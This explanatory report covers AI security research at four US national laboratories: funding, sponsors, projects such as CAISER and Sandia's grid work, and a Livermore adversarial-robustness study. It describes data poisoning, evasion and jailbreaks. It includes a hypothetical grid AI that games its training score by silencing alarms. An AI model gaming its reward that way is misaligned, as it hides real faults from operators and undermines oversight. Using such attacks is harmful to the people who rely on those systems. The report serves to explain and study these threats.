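# AI security research at the US national laboratories: Oak Ridge's center and its counterparts

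## What the laboratories are and what AI security means

AI security research at the US national laboratories is the study of how people attack AI systems, how those systems fail, and when people can rely on them. The Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, and at least four have a unit or program for this research. The best known is the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which the laboratory announced in September 2023. Comparable work takes place at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State and at Lawrence Livermore in California and Sandia in New Mexico, two laboratories whose primary mission is nuclear weapons. "AI security" can mean several quite different activities at these laboratories, and it matters a good deal which one a laboratory means and who pays for it.

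### A government site with a private employer

The basic arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, when the government asked the University of California to operate what is now Los Alamos. The government owned the land, buildings and instruments, and the university provided the staff and their managers, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*. *Science and Technology on a Mission* (Antoun, 2026), a set of slides from Livermore, says that 16 of the 17 laboratories still work this way.

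Legally, these 16 laboratories are "federally funded research and development centers". Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, an overview for Congress, explains how such a center differs from an ordinary contractor. It exists to meet a long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor the market can meet as well. It may see government and supplier data, some of it sensitive or proprietary, that an ordinary contractor would not see. In return, it must act in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its activities to its sponsoring agency, and it may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. This arrangement suits AI security rather well, because a company that would never show the inside of its model to a rival, or a utility that would never publish the layout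 of its grid, takes less risk in sharing that information with a laboratory.

Because the contractor employs the researchers, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply, which presumably helps because technology companies compete for the same people. Each contract term lasts up to five years, but a contractor can run a laboratory for generations. Battelle, a nonprofit research organization, has run Pacific Northwest since the mid-1960s, and the government has never opened that contract to competition, according to the Department of Energy's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that oversees Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos, has extended the subsidiary's contract to as late as April 2037 without inviting other offers, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends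 Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*.

People have long disagreed about how much freedom the contractors have. Gallo recounts complaints in Congress that the department supervises them too loosely, and a joint 2013 complaint from three think tanks of differing politics that its officials preapprove and double-check decisions that research teams should make. Both complaints matter here because a laboratory and its customers each choose part of its AI agenda.

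### Who can pay

Each laboratory has one office in the department as its steward. The Office of Science is steward of ten, including Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest. It grades their contractors every year, and the grades determine the contractors' fees and can extend their contracts, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*. The steward need not be a laboratory's main customer. The sponsor of any piece of work is the office or agency that pays for it.

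The figures below are in millions of dollars for fiscal year 2025 and come from the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). The operators are taken from the department's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026). The percentages are calculated from the dollar figures. The totals are the costs on which each laboratory calculates an overhead charge, and they are lower than its full budget.

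| Laboratory | Operator | Steward | Total costs | Paid by NNSA | Paid by Office of Science | Paid from outside the department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | UT-Battelle | Office of Science | 2,127 | 311 | 1,057 | 360 (17%) |
| Pacific Northwest | Battelle | Office of Science | 1,583 | 446 | 286 | 421 (27%) |
| Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security | NNSA | 2,986 | 2,333 | 86 | 440 (15%) |
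| Sandia | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | NNSA | 4,843 | 3,045 | 85 | 1,405 (29%) |

The Defense Department supplies more than 90% of Sandia's outside money. At Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, most of the outside money is reported in a single category for sources other than Defense and Homeland Security, with no further breakdown.

Work for other agencies is called Strategic Partnership Projects. The Department of Energy's *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), an order that took its current form in August, requires a federal official to certify, before a laboratory accepts a job, that the work fits the missions of the department and the laboratory, will not harm the department's own programs there, will not put the laboratory in direct competition with private firms, and will not burden the department later. A laboratory may not bid directly against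 other applicants, and the sponsor pays the full cost. The Department of Homeland Security has its own statutory route, which a separate order governs (Department of Energy, 2026).

Companies can buy research too. The conditions in the Department of Energy's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) are much the same, with added rules on trade secrets and export controls. Some information the parties exchange may be exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. A company can also sign a cooperative research agreement, under which its staff and the laboratory's staff work on a problem together.

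A laboratory can also fund research of its own choosing through Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), which has no appropriation of its own. The laboratory adds a percentage to the cost of its work for every customer and spends the proceeds on projects that its staff propose and the Department of Energy reviews before they start. The department reports that the 17 laboratories spent $1.01 billion on 2,648 LDRD projects in fiscal year 2025. When a paper on AI security credits LDRD, the Pentagon may therefore have paid for part of the work without ordering it or even knowing about it. In their report on the 2004 spending bill, House appropriators complained that laboratory directors could pool defense and civilian money at will.

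The weapons laboratories have more money for research of their own choosing. In 2015, Congress set the minimum at 5 percent of their national security funds and the maximum at 7 percent. Livermore charged 5.9 percent in 2025 and Sandia 5.5 percent, while Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest each charged about 3 percent. Sandia had $265 million for this research and Pacific Northwest had $47 million.

### Weapons laboratories and science laboratories

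The steward shapes a laboratory's AI work fairly directly. At an NNSA laboratory, much of the important data is classified, the computers that hold it are not connected to the internet, and a wrong answer can affect a nuclear weapon. Researchers there have reason to ask whether a model can be trusted with a single decision of very high consequence. Antoun lists "model safety and trust" among Livermore's AI activities, along with strategic deterrence and the synthesis of materials, and mentions a system at Los Alamos that runs OpenAI models for classified work. An Office of Science laboratory relies more on open publication and university partnerships, though the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* calls for a balance there too between open science and "the practical concerns of national security".

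This is only a tendency, and a project's sponsor is usually a better guide to its purpose than the laboratory's steward. Pacific Northwest belongs to the Office of Science, but NNSA funded 50 percent more work there than the Office of Science did. Oak Ridge, also an Office of Science laboratory, chose four national security subjects for CAISER to begin with, including nuclear nonproliferation and geospatial intelligence.

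### Five things that "security" can mean

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's announcement of CAISER, *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research*, shows how broad the term "AI security" can be. It mentions malicious training data and a few strips of black tape that make a stop sign unrecognizable to a car's autopilot, both of which are ways of attacking an AI system. It mentions deepfakes, which come from AI systems that work properly but are used to deceive. The announcement also names AI for cybersecurity as one of the center's first subjects, and there the AI may be protecting some other computer.

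Suppose a utility installs an AI system to help run a regional power grid. The system reads measurements from substations, forecasts demand, ranks alarms by urgency and suggests switching steps to human operators.

AI can be used to defend other systems. For example, an AI monitoring a power grid might detect a break-in to the grid's operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. It could flag a login at an odd hour, followed by a command to a circuit breaker that no operator normally sends. This work is valuable, but it reveals little about whether the AI itself is safe to depend on.

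Suppose that months earlier the intruder had slipped false records into the system's training data, labeling traffic from his own machines "normal". The system would raise no alarm when he arrived, and an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem because the system is accurate on everything else. This is data poisoning, one form of adversarial attack, which is any deliberate attempt to make a model err, misbehave or leak information. An attacker who cannot reach the training data can instead use evasion, which means altering what the finished system sees, as with the tape on the stop sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies such attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Protection against these attacks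 is the security of AI in the strict sense.

Misuse is a person's use of a working AI system to do harm, and it can happen without any tampering. For example, an outsider who gets hold of an operator's password could ask the system which two substations would black out the most customers if both went down, and get a correct answer. Ordinary engineering improvements make this worse, because a saboteur gets better advice from a more accurate grid model. The developers might train the system to refuse such questions, but the outsider might then try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak is both an attack on the model and a means of misuse, so Vassilev and colleagues treat misuse as one of the goals an attacker may have.

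Then an ice storm arrives that is unlike any in the training data. The system forecasts demand far too low and ranks the wrong alarms first. It fails without any attack because it is unreliable outside the conditions it learned from. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws such as inaccuracy when no adversary causes them. That boundary is sensible for a study of attacks, but it leaves out much of what a utility would worry about.

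The last and least familiar case is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, without an outside attacker. The developers scored the system during training on how few alarms remained open at the end of a shift. Repairing a fault closes its alarm, but silencing the alarm closes it faster, so the system learns to silence alarms. This can look like the ice storm error, in which the system's predictions were wrong, but here the system correctly predicts that silencing alarms raises its score. More training against the same score would therefore only strengthen the behavior. People who study misalignment mostly have far more capable systems in mind than an alarm sorter, but the problem has the same structure.

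Poisoning, the storm and the badly chosen score can all leave a fault on the line without an alert on the screen, so an operator in the control room may not be able to tell them apart. Their remedies differ, however. Poisoning calls for control over who can access the training data, the storm for data from rare weather, and the badly chosen score for a different score. A test that finds one cause can easily miss the others. The term "misaligned" can also cause confusion, because Vassilev and colleagues list "misaligned outputs" among the violations that an attacker may cause, whereas misalignment in the sense above needs no attacker.

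Two more terms, red teaming and AI assurance, name methods of inquiry that apply across the five cases. Red teaming is testing a system by acting as its attacker. A red team hired by the utility would try to poison the data or get the system to comply with requests it is meant to refuse, but it might well never consider the effects of ice. AI assurance is the gathering of evidence that an AI system is fit for a stated use. If the use is "rank alarms for operators in January", the evidence has to cover attackers, storms and the score, and it would do little to show that the system is fit for any other use.

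### What the public record can show

Evidence on the laboratories' work comes from budgets, contracts and announcements; published experiments; platforms on which researchers test models; papers that propose new methods; evaluations with other agencies and AI companies; and counts of what the laboratories have made public. All of this evidence is screened before release. The Department of Energy's *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026) sets a policy of giving the public timely access to research results as far as law, security and privacy allow. The department also requires its own intelligence office to separately approve work for intelligence agencies, and an oversight committee to review special access programs, which limit knowledge of a project more tightly than ordinary classification does. A laboratory with no public paper on misalignment may therefore still have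 studied it. Livermore and Sandia draw most of their money from NNSA and the Pentagon and probably hold back more than Oak Ridge does, so comparing publication lists will tend to understate their work.

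## The AI security units at four laboratories, and who pays for them

Of the four laboratories, only Oak Ridge has publicly set up a standing unit solely for AI security. Pacific Northwest has a center for all of its AI work, including security. Livermore and Sandia run AI security programs and projects, but neither publicly lists a dedicated unit. It is much harder to tell who pays for this work than who is in charge of it, because none of the four publishes a budget or staff count for it.

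### Oak Ridge's center

Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in September 2023 (Ballard, *ORNL launches new Center for AI Security Research*, September 27, 2023). The center extended an older initiative at the laboratory, Artificial Intelligence for Science and National Security. Its staff were to study AI's vulnerabilities and the threats it poses to national security, develop ways to test AI tools and products, write strategic reports with industry and national security partners, and educate the public, policymakers and security officials. They were to start with cybersecurity, biometrics (recognizing people by their faces or other physical traits), geospatial intelligence (much of it the reading of satellite images) and nuclear nonproliferation.

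The founding director, Edmon Begoli, was then head of the laboratory's Advanced Intelligent Systems section. That section has one group for biometrics and another that tries to keep AI-based cyber defenses robust against attack, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Advanced Intelligent Systems Section*. Begoli's staff were therefore probably already familiar with two of the four domains. Amir Sadovnik, one of the founders, is the research lead. He was an assistant professor at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, before joining the laboratory, and he leads projects on AI risk, adversarial attacks and the vulnerabilities of large language models, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Dr. Amir Sadovnik*.

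GovCIO Media's *Energy Researchers Aim For Holistic Approach to AI Issues* quotes Begoli as saying that he and his colleagues formed the center to work on problems that "nobody is truly systematically looking at". That is a strong claim, given that the laboratory's own announcement cited earlier research on poisoned training data and altered stop signs. The center was new more in giving the subject a permanent home at a national laboratory with very large computers.

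CAISER held a one-day summit for 40 researchers and guests, and the program gives some idea of the staff's early work. They spoke about the pros and cons of AI in face recognition, ways to influence a language model without access to its algorithm, and "polyglot" files, which are valid as two file types at once and so can evade a scanner that checks for only one. The afternoon went to philosophical discussion of the nature of AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems*. Polyglot files are also a problem for ordinary cybersecurity, so the center's work was somewhat broader than AI security.

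### What changed at Oak Ridge by 2026

By March 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's description of its center, in *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, listed four "research pillars" instead of the earlier four tasks.

The first pillar is assessing an entire AI system, including its hardware, software, data sources and the people who run it. At the utility with the alarm-sorting system, an assessor would test the model and also ask who can edit the training data and whether an operator can overrule a bad ranking. The second pillar is testing at very large scale on Frontier, an Oak Ridge supercomputer that performs more than a billion billion calculations per second, so it can run many probes of a model at once. The third, research into new attacks and defenses, is the closest to the original tasks and includes the center's testing tools, Photon and Lantern. The fourth is TinyML,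 which means developing models small enough to run on a microcontroller, the kind of cheap chip found in household appliances, and robust enough to keep working under attack.

Strategic reports and public education no longer appear among the center's headline activities. The addition of TinyML is a more interesting change, because it means that CAISER now builds AI systems as well as looking for faults in them. Autonomous systems such as drones, vehicles and robots have replaced biometrics in the center's list of domains, although staff still study weaknesses in biometric systems. Military uses are also more prominent, with references to battlefield assessments and to autonomy in "contested" environments, where an enemy is trying to interfere.

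This is partly Begoli's own choice. At a Washington technology fair, he presented security assessments and TinyML as his team's two key innovations, according to GovCIO Media's *Inside Oak Ridge National Lab’s Pioneer Approach to AI*. The Air Force is the other likely influence. According to FORNL (2024), a group of friends of the laboratory, Oak Ridge and Vanderbilt University announced an AI assurance partnership in May 2024. Its first purpose was to help the Air Force use autonomous vehicles. Their example was the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that had recently carried the Secretary of the Air Force through simulated combat maneuvers under AI control.

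Vanderbilt contributes research on machines that combine learned software with physical parts, and Oak Ridge contributes its computers and CAISER. Together they are to produce evidence that lets Air Force systems meet the Defense Department's rules for Continuous Authorization to Operate, under which a system stays approved only while its owner keeps monitoring its security. One stated aim is to give decision-makers "the confidence to rapidly adopt and deploy" AI. That wording is a little worrying, because an honest assurance program must be able to conclude that an aircraft is not ready. The partners also promise to test how well AI tools withstand realistic conditions, and those tests could lead to that conclusion.

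### Pacific Northwest's hub for all AI work

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory launched the Center for AI @PNNL in December 2023, three months after Oak Ridge's announcement, and took nearly the opposite approach. The laboratory's *The Center for AI @ PNNL Helps Keep U.S. at Forefront* (2024) describes a "virtual research hub" meant to coordinate AI work already under way across the laboratory, from the study of proteins and the climate to cybersecurity and the power grid.

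The center's focuses include making AI safe and trustworthy, especially in places like the power grid, and training people in AI. By May 2024 the laboratory had taught short AI courses to hundreds of people, including some from the agencies that sponsor its research. Staff were also working with an Energy Department policy office on PermitAI, which uses language models to speed up environmental permits. Very little of this AI work concerns AI security.

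Pacific Northwest National Laboratory defines assurance broadly, including failures caused by flaws in design and development as well as those caused by adversaries, whereas Oak Ridge's description of CAISER concentrates on adversaries. Research at Pacific Northwest on how an ice storm affects the alarm sorter would fit the laboratory's definition. The arrangement may also make it easier for the people who model the grid to work with the people who test AI. But it makes laboratories harder to compare, because the number of people working on security can't be inferred from the center's size.

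### Livermore and Sandia have projects instead of units

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL 2026 Investment Strategy for Science and Technology* lists 16 institutes and centers organized by discipline, from accelerator mass spectrometry to space science, but none for AI security. AI is also not one of the laboratory's seven "core competencies", on the grounds that it is part of everything the laboratory does. Two general bodies, the Data Science Institute and the AI Innovation Incubator, coordinate the laboratory's AI work, according to its *AI at LLNL*.

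Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's FLASK project is developing AI that proposes new molecules, particularly explosives and other energetic materials, and ways to make them. The laboratory gives two reasons for training its own models or retraining open ones. Existing models do not know enough of this chemistry, and their guardrails stop researchers from using them productively. Refusing to help with explosives is a sensible protection against misuse in a public chatbot, but a weapons laboratory needs a model that will help with them. Livermore must therefore find another way to control who uses the model.

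Sandia has no public AI security unit either. *Artificial Intelligence at Sandia* lists "trusted AI" as one of three main lines of work, alongside the design of computers and the use of machine learning in science, but lists no center for it. The laboratory's best-documented AI security projects concern the power grid. The manager who speaks for them publicly runs the Grid Security and Communication department, so the projects appear to belong to people whose main job is protecting the grid.

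Calling the work a unit rather than a set of projects is partly a matter of presentation, because CAISER's researchers need sponsors as much as Sandia's do. But a unit has a director who can set an agenda, and it can outlast any one contract, whereas a project's staff may move to another subject when the sponsor stops paying. Livermore and Sandia could also have unlisted classified units.

### CAISER's partners, and whether they pay

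Oak Ridge named two federal partners when it launched CAISER: the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate and the Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate. Senior officials from both welcomed the center in the announcement, and Colonel Fred Garcia, the head of the Air Force directorate, was "excited to be part of this new research venture". Neither the officials nor the laboratory mentioned the partners paying for it.

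An agency called a "partner" is not necessarily paying for the work. Partners are quite often customers, because Strategic Partnership Projects are paid work, but an agency can also be a partner by lending data, equipment or expert staff. The Air Force is clearly the intended user of the Vanderbilt work, so it is probably paying for it, but the announcement of that partnership doesn't list a sponsor or an amount.

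Homeland Security's science directorate has asked Congress for $73.9 million in fiscal year 2027 for research on cyber threats, infrastructure and national resilience, including AI security and assurance, according to GovWin IQ's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2027 Budget Request Highlights*. Nothing in the request ties this money to Oak Ridge, so none of it should be counted as CAISER's income. Public evidence shows that both agencies support CAISER but does not confirm either as a sponsor.

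### The energy security office and its four Sandia projects

At Sandia, it is much clearer who pays for the work. The Energy Department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) has funded four projects that Sandia leads, according to the lab's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*. CESER is interested in utilities' AI because the department acts through it as the government's lead agency for protecting the energy sector.

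The money comes from the AI-FORTS program, which the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* divides into three pillars. "Secure From AI" covers defending energy systems against attackers who use AI tools to break in. "Secure With AI" covers using AI to help defenders, for example by spotting intrusions. "Secure AI" covers protecting the AI that utilities use, and is the only pillar that is about the security of AI in the strict sense.

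Most of the Sandia work belongs to the first two pillars. CyPhyAI, for instance, combines data from computer networks with physical measurements from the equipment those networks control. If someone logs in to a substation from an unfamiliar address and the voltage there dips slightly a minute later, either event alone might be harmless, but together they suggest an attack. CyPhyAI is then meant to choose a response that covers both the network and the electrical equipment, and either recommend it to an operator or carry it out itself. Sandia hopes this will be fast enough to stop one failure from setting off others. However, an attacker who could fool the system might get it to disconnect healthy equipment.

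CALYPSO is also a tool for defenders, but with more emphasis on explanation. It is meant to detect an attack, tell the people on duty what caused the alarm, and show its confidence level. Sandia wants it to run on edge computing devices, which are small computers near the equipment, so that utilities can install it easily. An operator who gets an alarm without an explanation has to either obey it blindly or ignore it. Sandia's goal is for operators to "eventually trust" such predictions. Whether they should depends on how often the explanations are right, and a convincing explanation of a false alarm could do more harm than no explanation.

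GANDALF applies large language models to the same task. Its designers want a model that can read tables of grid data, detect anomalies, help locate the threat and explain its findings in words. GANDALF builds on an earlier Sandia project on communications and cybersecurity at the edge of the grid. Language models are trained mostly on text, so they may not beat an ordinary statistical detector at finding odd values in columns of numbers. The team plans to measure the model's accuracy and speed, and to develop ways of quantifying its hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

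STAISYS is the project that deals most directly with attacks on AI. Its researchers will build software copies of energy systems, put AI into them, and attack the AI. They will also write out "AI kill chains", the steps an attacker takes from first access to damage. They will design each experiment statistically so that they can estimate how much damage each form of attack does and how uncertain that estimate is. The findings would be relevant to systems like CyPhyAI, which will need this sort of test before a utility lets it act alone.

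On this reading, one of the four projects is mainly about the security of AI, two include some work on whether the AI can be trusted, and the fourth is a defensive tool. Counting all of AI-FORTS as AI security research would overstate how much of that research CESER pays for.

Sandia does not give an amount for any of the four. Its notice is dated August 18, 2026, but the program is older, since the department compares its 2027 plans for AI-FORTS with spending in fiscal year 2025.

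CESER also worked with Livermore to develop Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models in the energy sector (FedScoop, *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, April 2026). Livermore lists CESER among its funders, so CESER probably paid for the testbed, but neither has published the cost.

### What the department's budget can settle

The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* totals AI spending across the department. The amounts below are in millions of dollars and cover all AI work, including purchases of commercial AI tools.

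| Part of the department | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CESER | 33.5 | 25.5 | 17.8 |
| NNSA, weapons | 118.3 | 219.8 | 161.6 |
| NNSA, nonproliferation | 47.9 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| Office of Science, computing research | 89.9 | 117.0 | 119.5 |
| Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum (new) | 0 | 0 | 1,200.0 |
| Whole department, including offices not listed here | 769.0 | 888.9 | 1,969.0 |

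CESER is the only one of these offices with a published AI program devoted mainly to security. Its total AI funding would fall by 47 percent between 2025 and 2027, but the Department of Energy expects AI-FORTS to continue in 2027 at a level "slightly" lower than in 2025. Perhaps AI-FORTS is only part of the total and other projects would take most of the cut.

The budget categories make this harder to check. MeriTalk reports that CESER's whole budget would fall from about $190 million in 2026 to about $160 million in 2027, while its research money would shift from traditional cybersecurity toward AI. Under a new budget structure, the category "risk management tools and technologies" would get nothing, yet the $17.8 million for AI in 2027 appears under that category. Budget officials may have kept the old label to make the years comparable, or they may have missed AI money in the new categories,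 in which case the true figure is higher.

Whatever the sum, the department plans to pay it as "direct lab funds". That suggests the laboratories would not have to compete with universities and companies for the money, although both can join as collaborators.

NNSA has far more money for AI than CESER does, but most of it goes toward using AI in weapons work. One item, in its nonproliferation budget, is close to AI security. It pays for a repeatable method of assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability and how AI affects threats to sensitive information. This report classes that work as research on misuse. NNSA does not give a separate amount for it or say which laboratories do it.

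A further $28.4 million comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology. The investment began in December 2025 and covers both AI security and cloud-based tools for nuclear emergency response, according to the fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. The published record does not show how the money is divided between the two or how much reaches a laboratory. NNSA had committed $7.8 million at the time of that record.

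The Office of Science's Advanced Scientific Computing Research program is the main public funder of the mathematics and computer science behind AI. Its plans for 2027 include ways to "benchmark, verify, and validate emerging AI capabilities", which could well produce methods of assurance. But the program has many other aims, and its money can easily be mistaken for security funding. At Pacific Northwest, for example, it pays for an AI project on computer memory, meant to give scientific programs faster access to more data.

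Laboratories also use their own LDRD money. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory credits it with helping to develop "trustworthy and safe AI systems", and Sandia's AI-FORTS projects build partly on earlier LDRD work. Neither laboratory gives an amount.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI. The Energy Department leads it, and the laboratories supply much of its computing and data. *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (Department of Energy, 2025) announced more than $320 million in investments on December 10. *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the department invited proposals for another $293 million to address 26 challenges in science and technology.

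The department has since selected 278 projects, of which its own laboratories lead 87, universities 168, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four, as MyChesCo's *Energy Department Selects 278 AI Research Projects Under Genesis Mission* reports. Livermore leads 10 first-phase projects and contributes to 19 more. Sandia contributes to 16 first-phase projects that other institutions lead, according to Sandia Lab News (2026). The two laboratories say these projects cover subjects such as materials, fusion, biology, quantum technology and the grid, and neither mentions a project on attacks against AI.

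The largest Genesis award is Prometheus, which will receive $60 million over three years if Congress provides the money. Idaho National Laboratory leads the project, with Oak Ridge, Sandia and Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois as partners. It aims to use AI to design, license, build and run nuclear reactors more quickly. A mistake by the AI could be very expensive, which would be a reason to give CAISER a prominent part, but the only partner publicly identified with AI security is a private company, HiddenLayer (2026), which announced its own role in a press release. Security researchers at Oak Ridge or Sandia may also be involved, and a company has reason to describe its own contribution first. Still, the project evidently does not have to rely on the laboratories for AI security.

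Officials connect existing security work to the Genesis Mission. The department presents AI-FORTS as part of its response to the president's order, and Edwards reports that Mjölnir advances the mission, but CESER sponsors both. Between fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the department's total AI money rose by 16 percent while CESER's fell by 24 percent. The Genesis Mission has so far brought the laboratories a great deal of money for using AI but no published increase for securing it. Some of the 278 projects may include security tasks that their short public descriptions leave out.

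Future funding depends on Congress. The department's 2027 request includes $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support the Genesis Mission and several new supercomputers. Without that office, the department's AI request is $769 million, 13 percent less than in 2026. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the request took the $1.2 billion from the Office of Science, but the House of Representatives' spending bill gave the new office nothing and the Office of Science $1.39 billion more than the administration had requested. If that version became law, the laboratories might still get much of the money, but through their old sponsor, the Office of Science.

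### Amounts by project

The table below lists the work with a named sponsor or partner. It includes Prometheus and the memory project, which are not mainly about AI security, because their funding could easily be mistaken for AI security funding.

| Sponsor or partner | Laboratory | Project | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory and Homeland Security (partners; payment unconfirmed) | Oak Ridge | CAISER | Not published | September 2023 |
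| Air Force (intended user; payment unconfirmed) | Oak Ridge, with Vanderbilt | AI assurance for autonomous vehicles | Not published | May 2024 |
| CESER | Sandia | CyPhyAI, CALYPSO, STAISYS and GANDALF | Not published | Notice of August 2026 |
| CESER (probable sponsor) | Livermore | Mjölnir testbed | Not published | April 2026 |
| NNSA | Not named | Assessment of how AI could help nuclear adversaries | Not published separately | 2027 request |
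| Technology Modernization Fund | NNSA; laboratories' share not published | Emergency response and AI security | $28.4 million | From December 2025 |
| Office of Science, computing research | Pacific Northwest | Computer memory for scientific AI | Not published | Current |
| Genesis Mission | Idaho, with Oak Ridge, Sandia and Argonne | Prometheus; security share not published | $60 million over three years | Selected by July 2026 |

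### Reading a sponsor from a paper

A published paper can sometimes identify a sponsor that the laboratory's website does not. The contract statement is usually the most conspicuous but the least useful for this purpose. Papers from Oak Ridge normally state that UT-Battelle wrote them under contract DE-AC05-00OR22725 with the Department of Energy. UT-Battelle runs the entire laboratory under that contract, so the same number appears on papers about unrelated subjects and can appear on a paper that the Air Force paid for. Papers from the other three laboratories have similar statements with their own contract numbers.

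The sponsor's name, if given, is usually in the acknowledgments, in a separate sentence that begins with something like "this work was supported by". An office or program named in that sentence is good evidence of who paid. A university coauthor's grant may appear there too, but it may have covered only that coauthor's time. Thanks for the use of a supercomputer can also be misleading. The Office of Science pays for Frontier, for example, but researchers with a different sponsor can apply to use it.

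The second place to look is the public database of the department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), which collects the laboratories' papers and reports. A record there normally has separate fields for the organization that did the research, the contract number and the sponsoring organization. The sponsor field may name a specific office, such as CESER, or an outside agency, but quite often it names only the Department of Energy, which adds nothing to what the contract number shows. When the record and the paper's acknowledgments disagree, the acknowledgments are usually more reliable, because the authors wrote them for that particular paper.

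Neither source gives the amount of money, and papers often appear a year or two after the sponsor paid for the work. Both also omit unpublished work, such as reports sent only to the sponsor or a company's proprietary test results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory acknowledges that many of its programs "do not publish in open literature". About three-quarters of its money for Strategic Partnership Projects comes from the Defense Department's research agency, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Such sponsors have the strongest reasons to keep research on AI weaknesses private. Counting acknowledgments will therefore tend to overstate the share of the Office of Science, whose researchers are expected to publish, and understate the share of military and intelligence sponsors.

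## Published experiments on attacks and defences

Changes to a photograph that a person barely notices can fool an image classifier. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* why nobody had solved this problem after a decade of work, even for a dataset of tiny images. All four researchers worked at Livermore, which funded the study with its own LDRD money.

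CIFAR-10 is a public collection of small color pictures in ten classes, such as horses, ships and frogs, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The best classifiers label nearly all of the test pictures correctly. When an attacker could alter every pixel a little, the best classifier before the Livermore work labeled only 71 percent correctly. Researchers call the percentage labeled correctly under attack the classifier's robustness. If nobody can make a classifier robust on ten kinds of picture, making a large language model robust may be impractical or even impossible.

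### Training on the worst case

The standard defense is adversarial training. In ordinary training, a computer shows the model a picture, measures how wrong the answer is (the "loss"), and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce that loss. In adversarial training, the computer first looks for the small change to the picture that makes the loss as large as possible. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture. In symbols:

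$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

In this formula, *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, and *δ* is the attacker's change to the picture. The model with weights *θ* gives the answer *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*+*δ*), and *L* is the loss on that answer. The condition under "max" limits the change to each color value in a pixel to at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. 𝔼 is the average over the pictures. The goal is to find the weights that give the lowest average loss when every picture is altered in the worst permitted way.

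No one can compute the worst case exactly, so the Livermore team approximated it. For each picture, the computer started with a small random change. It then nudged every pixel in the direction that raised the loss and trimmed any change over the limit, doing this ten times before each adjustment of the weights. A training step therefore took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The team also used a version of the loss that depends partly on accuracy on unaltered pictures.

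For the utility's alarm sorter, *x* would be a set of substation readings and *δ* a falsification too small for an operator to notice. Adversarial training would prepare the sorter only for falsifications within the limit its developers chose. An intruder who could alter the readings by twice that limit could make changes larger than any in the sorter's training examples.

### What more computing can buy

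The results may have been poor because the models and datasets were too small. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, there was only anecdotal evidence that larger ones were more robust. The team tested this by training models of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters (weights), on between 5 million and 100 million pictures. CIFAR-10 is far too small for that, so they used synthetic pictures from image generators.

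They also varied the quality of those pictures, which they measured using the Fréchet inception distance. This metric compares the statistics of a synthetic set with those of the real one, and a perfect match scores zero. The seven synthetic sets scored from 35.5 down to 1.65.

The team then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into it:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

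*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures, and *A*, *α* and *β* are constants the team estimated from its training runs. *B′* and *E′* depend on the quality of the pictures. A bigger model shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither affects *E′*, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The team estimated that better pictures would reduce *E′* only a little, from 0.56 for one of the best generators to 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one.

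The formula accurately predicted losses on two synthetic datasets that the team had not used to fit it. It fitted badly when the team included the worst pictures, so they also tried a more complicated formula, which led to much the same conclusions.

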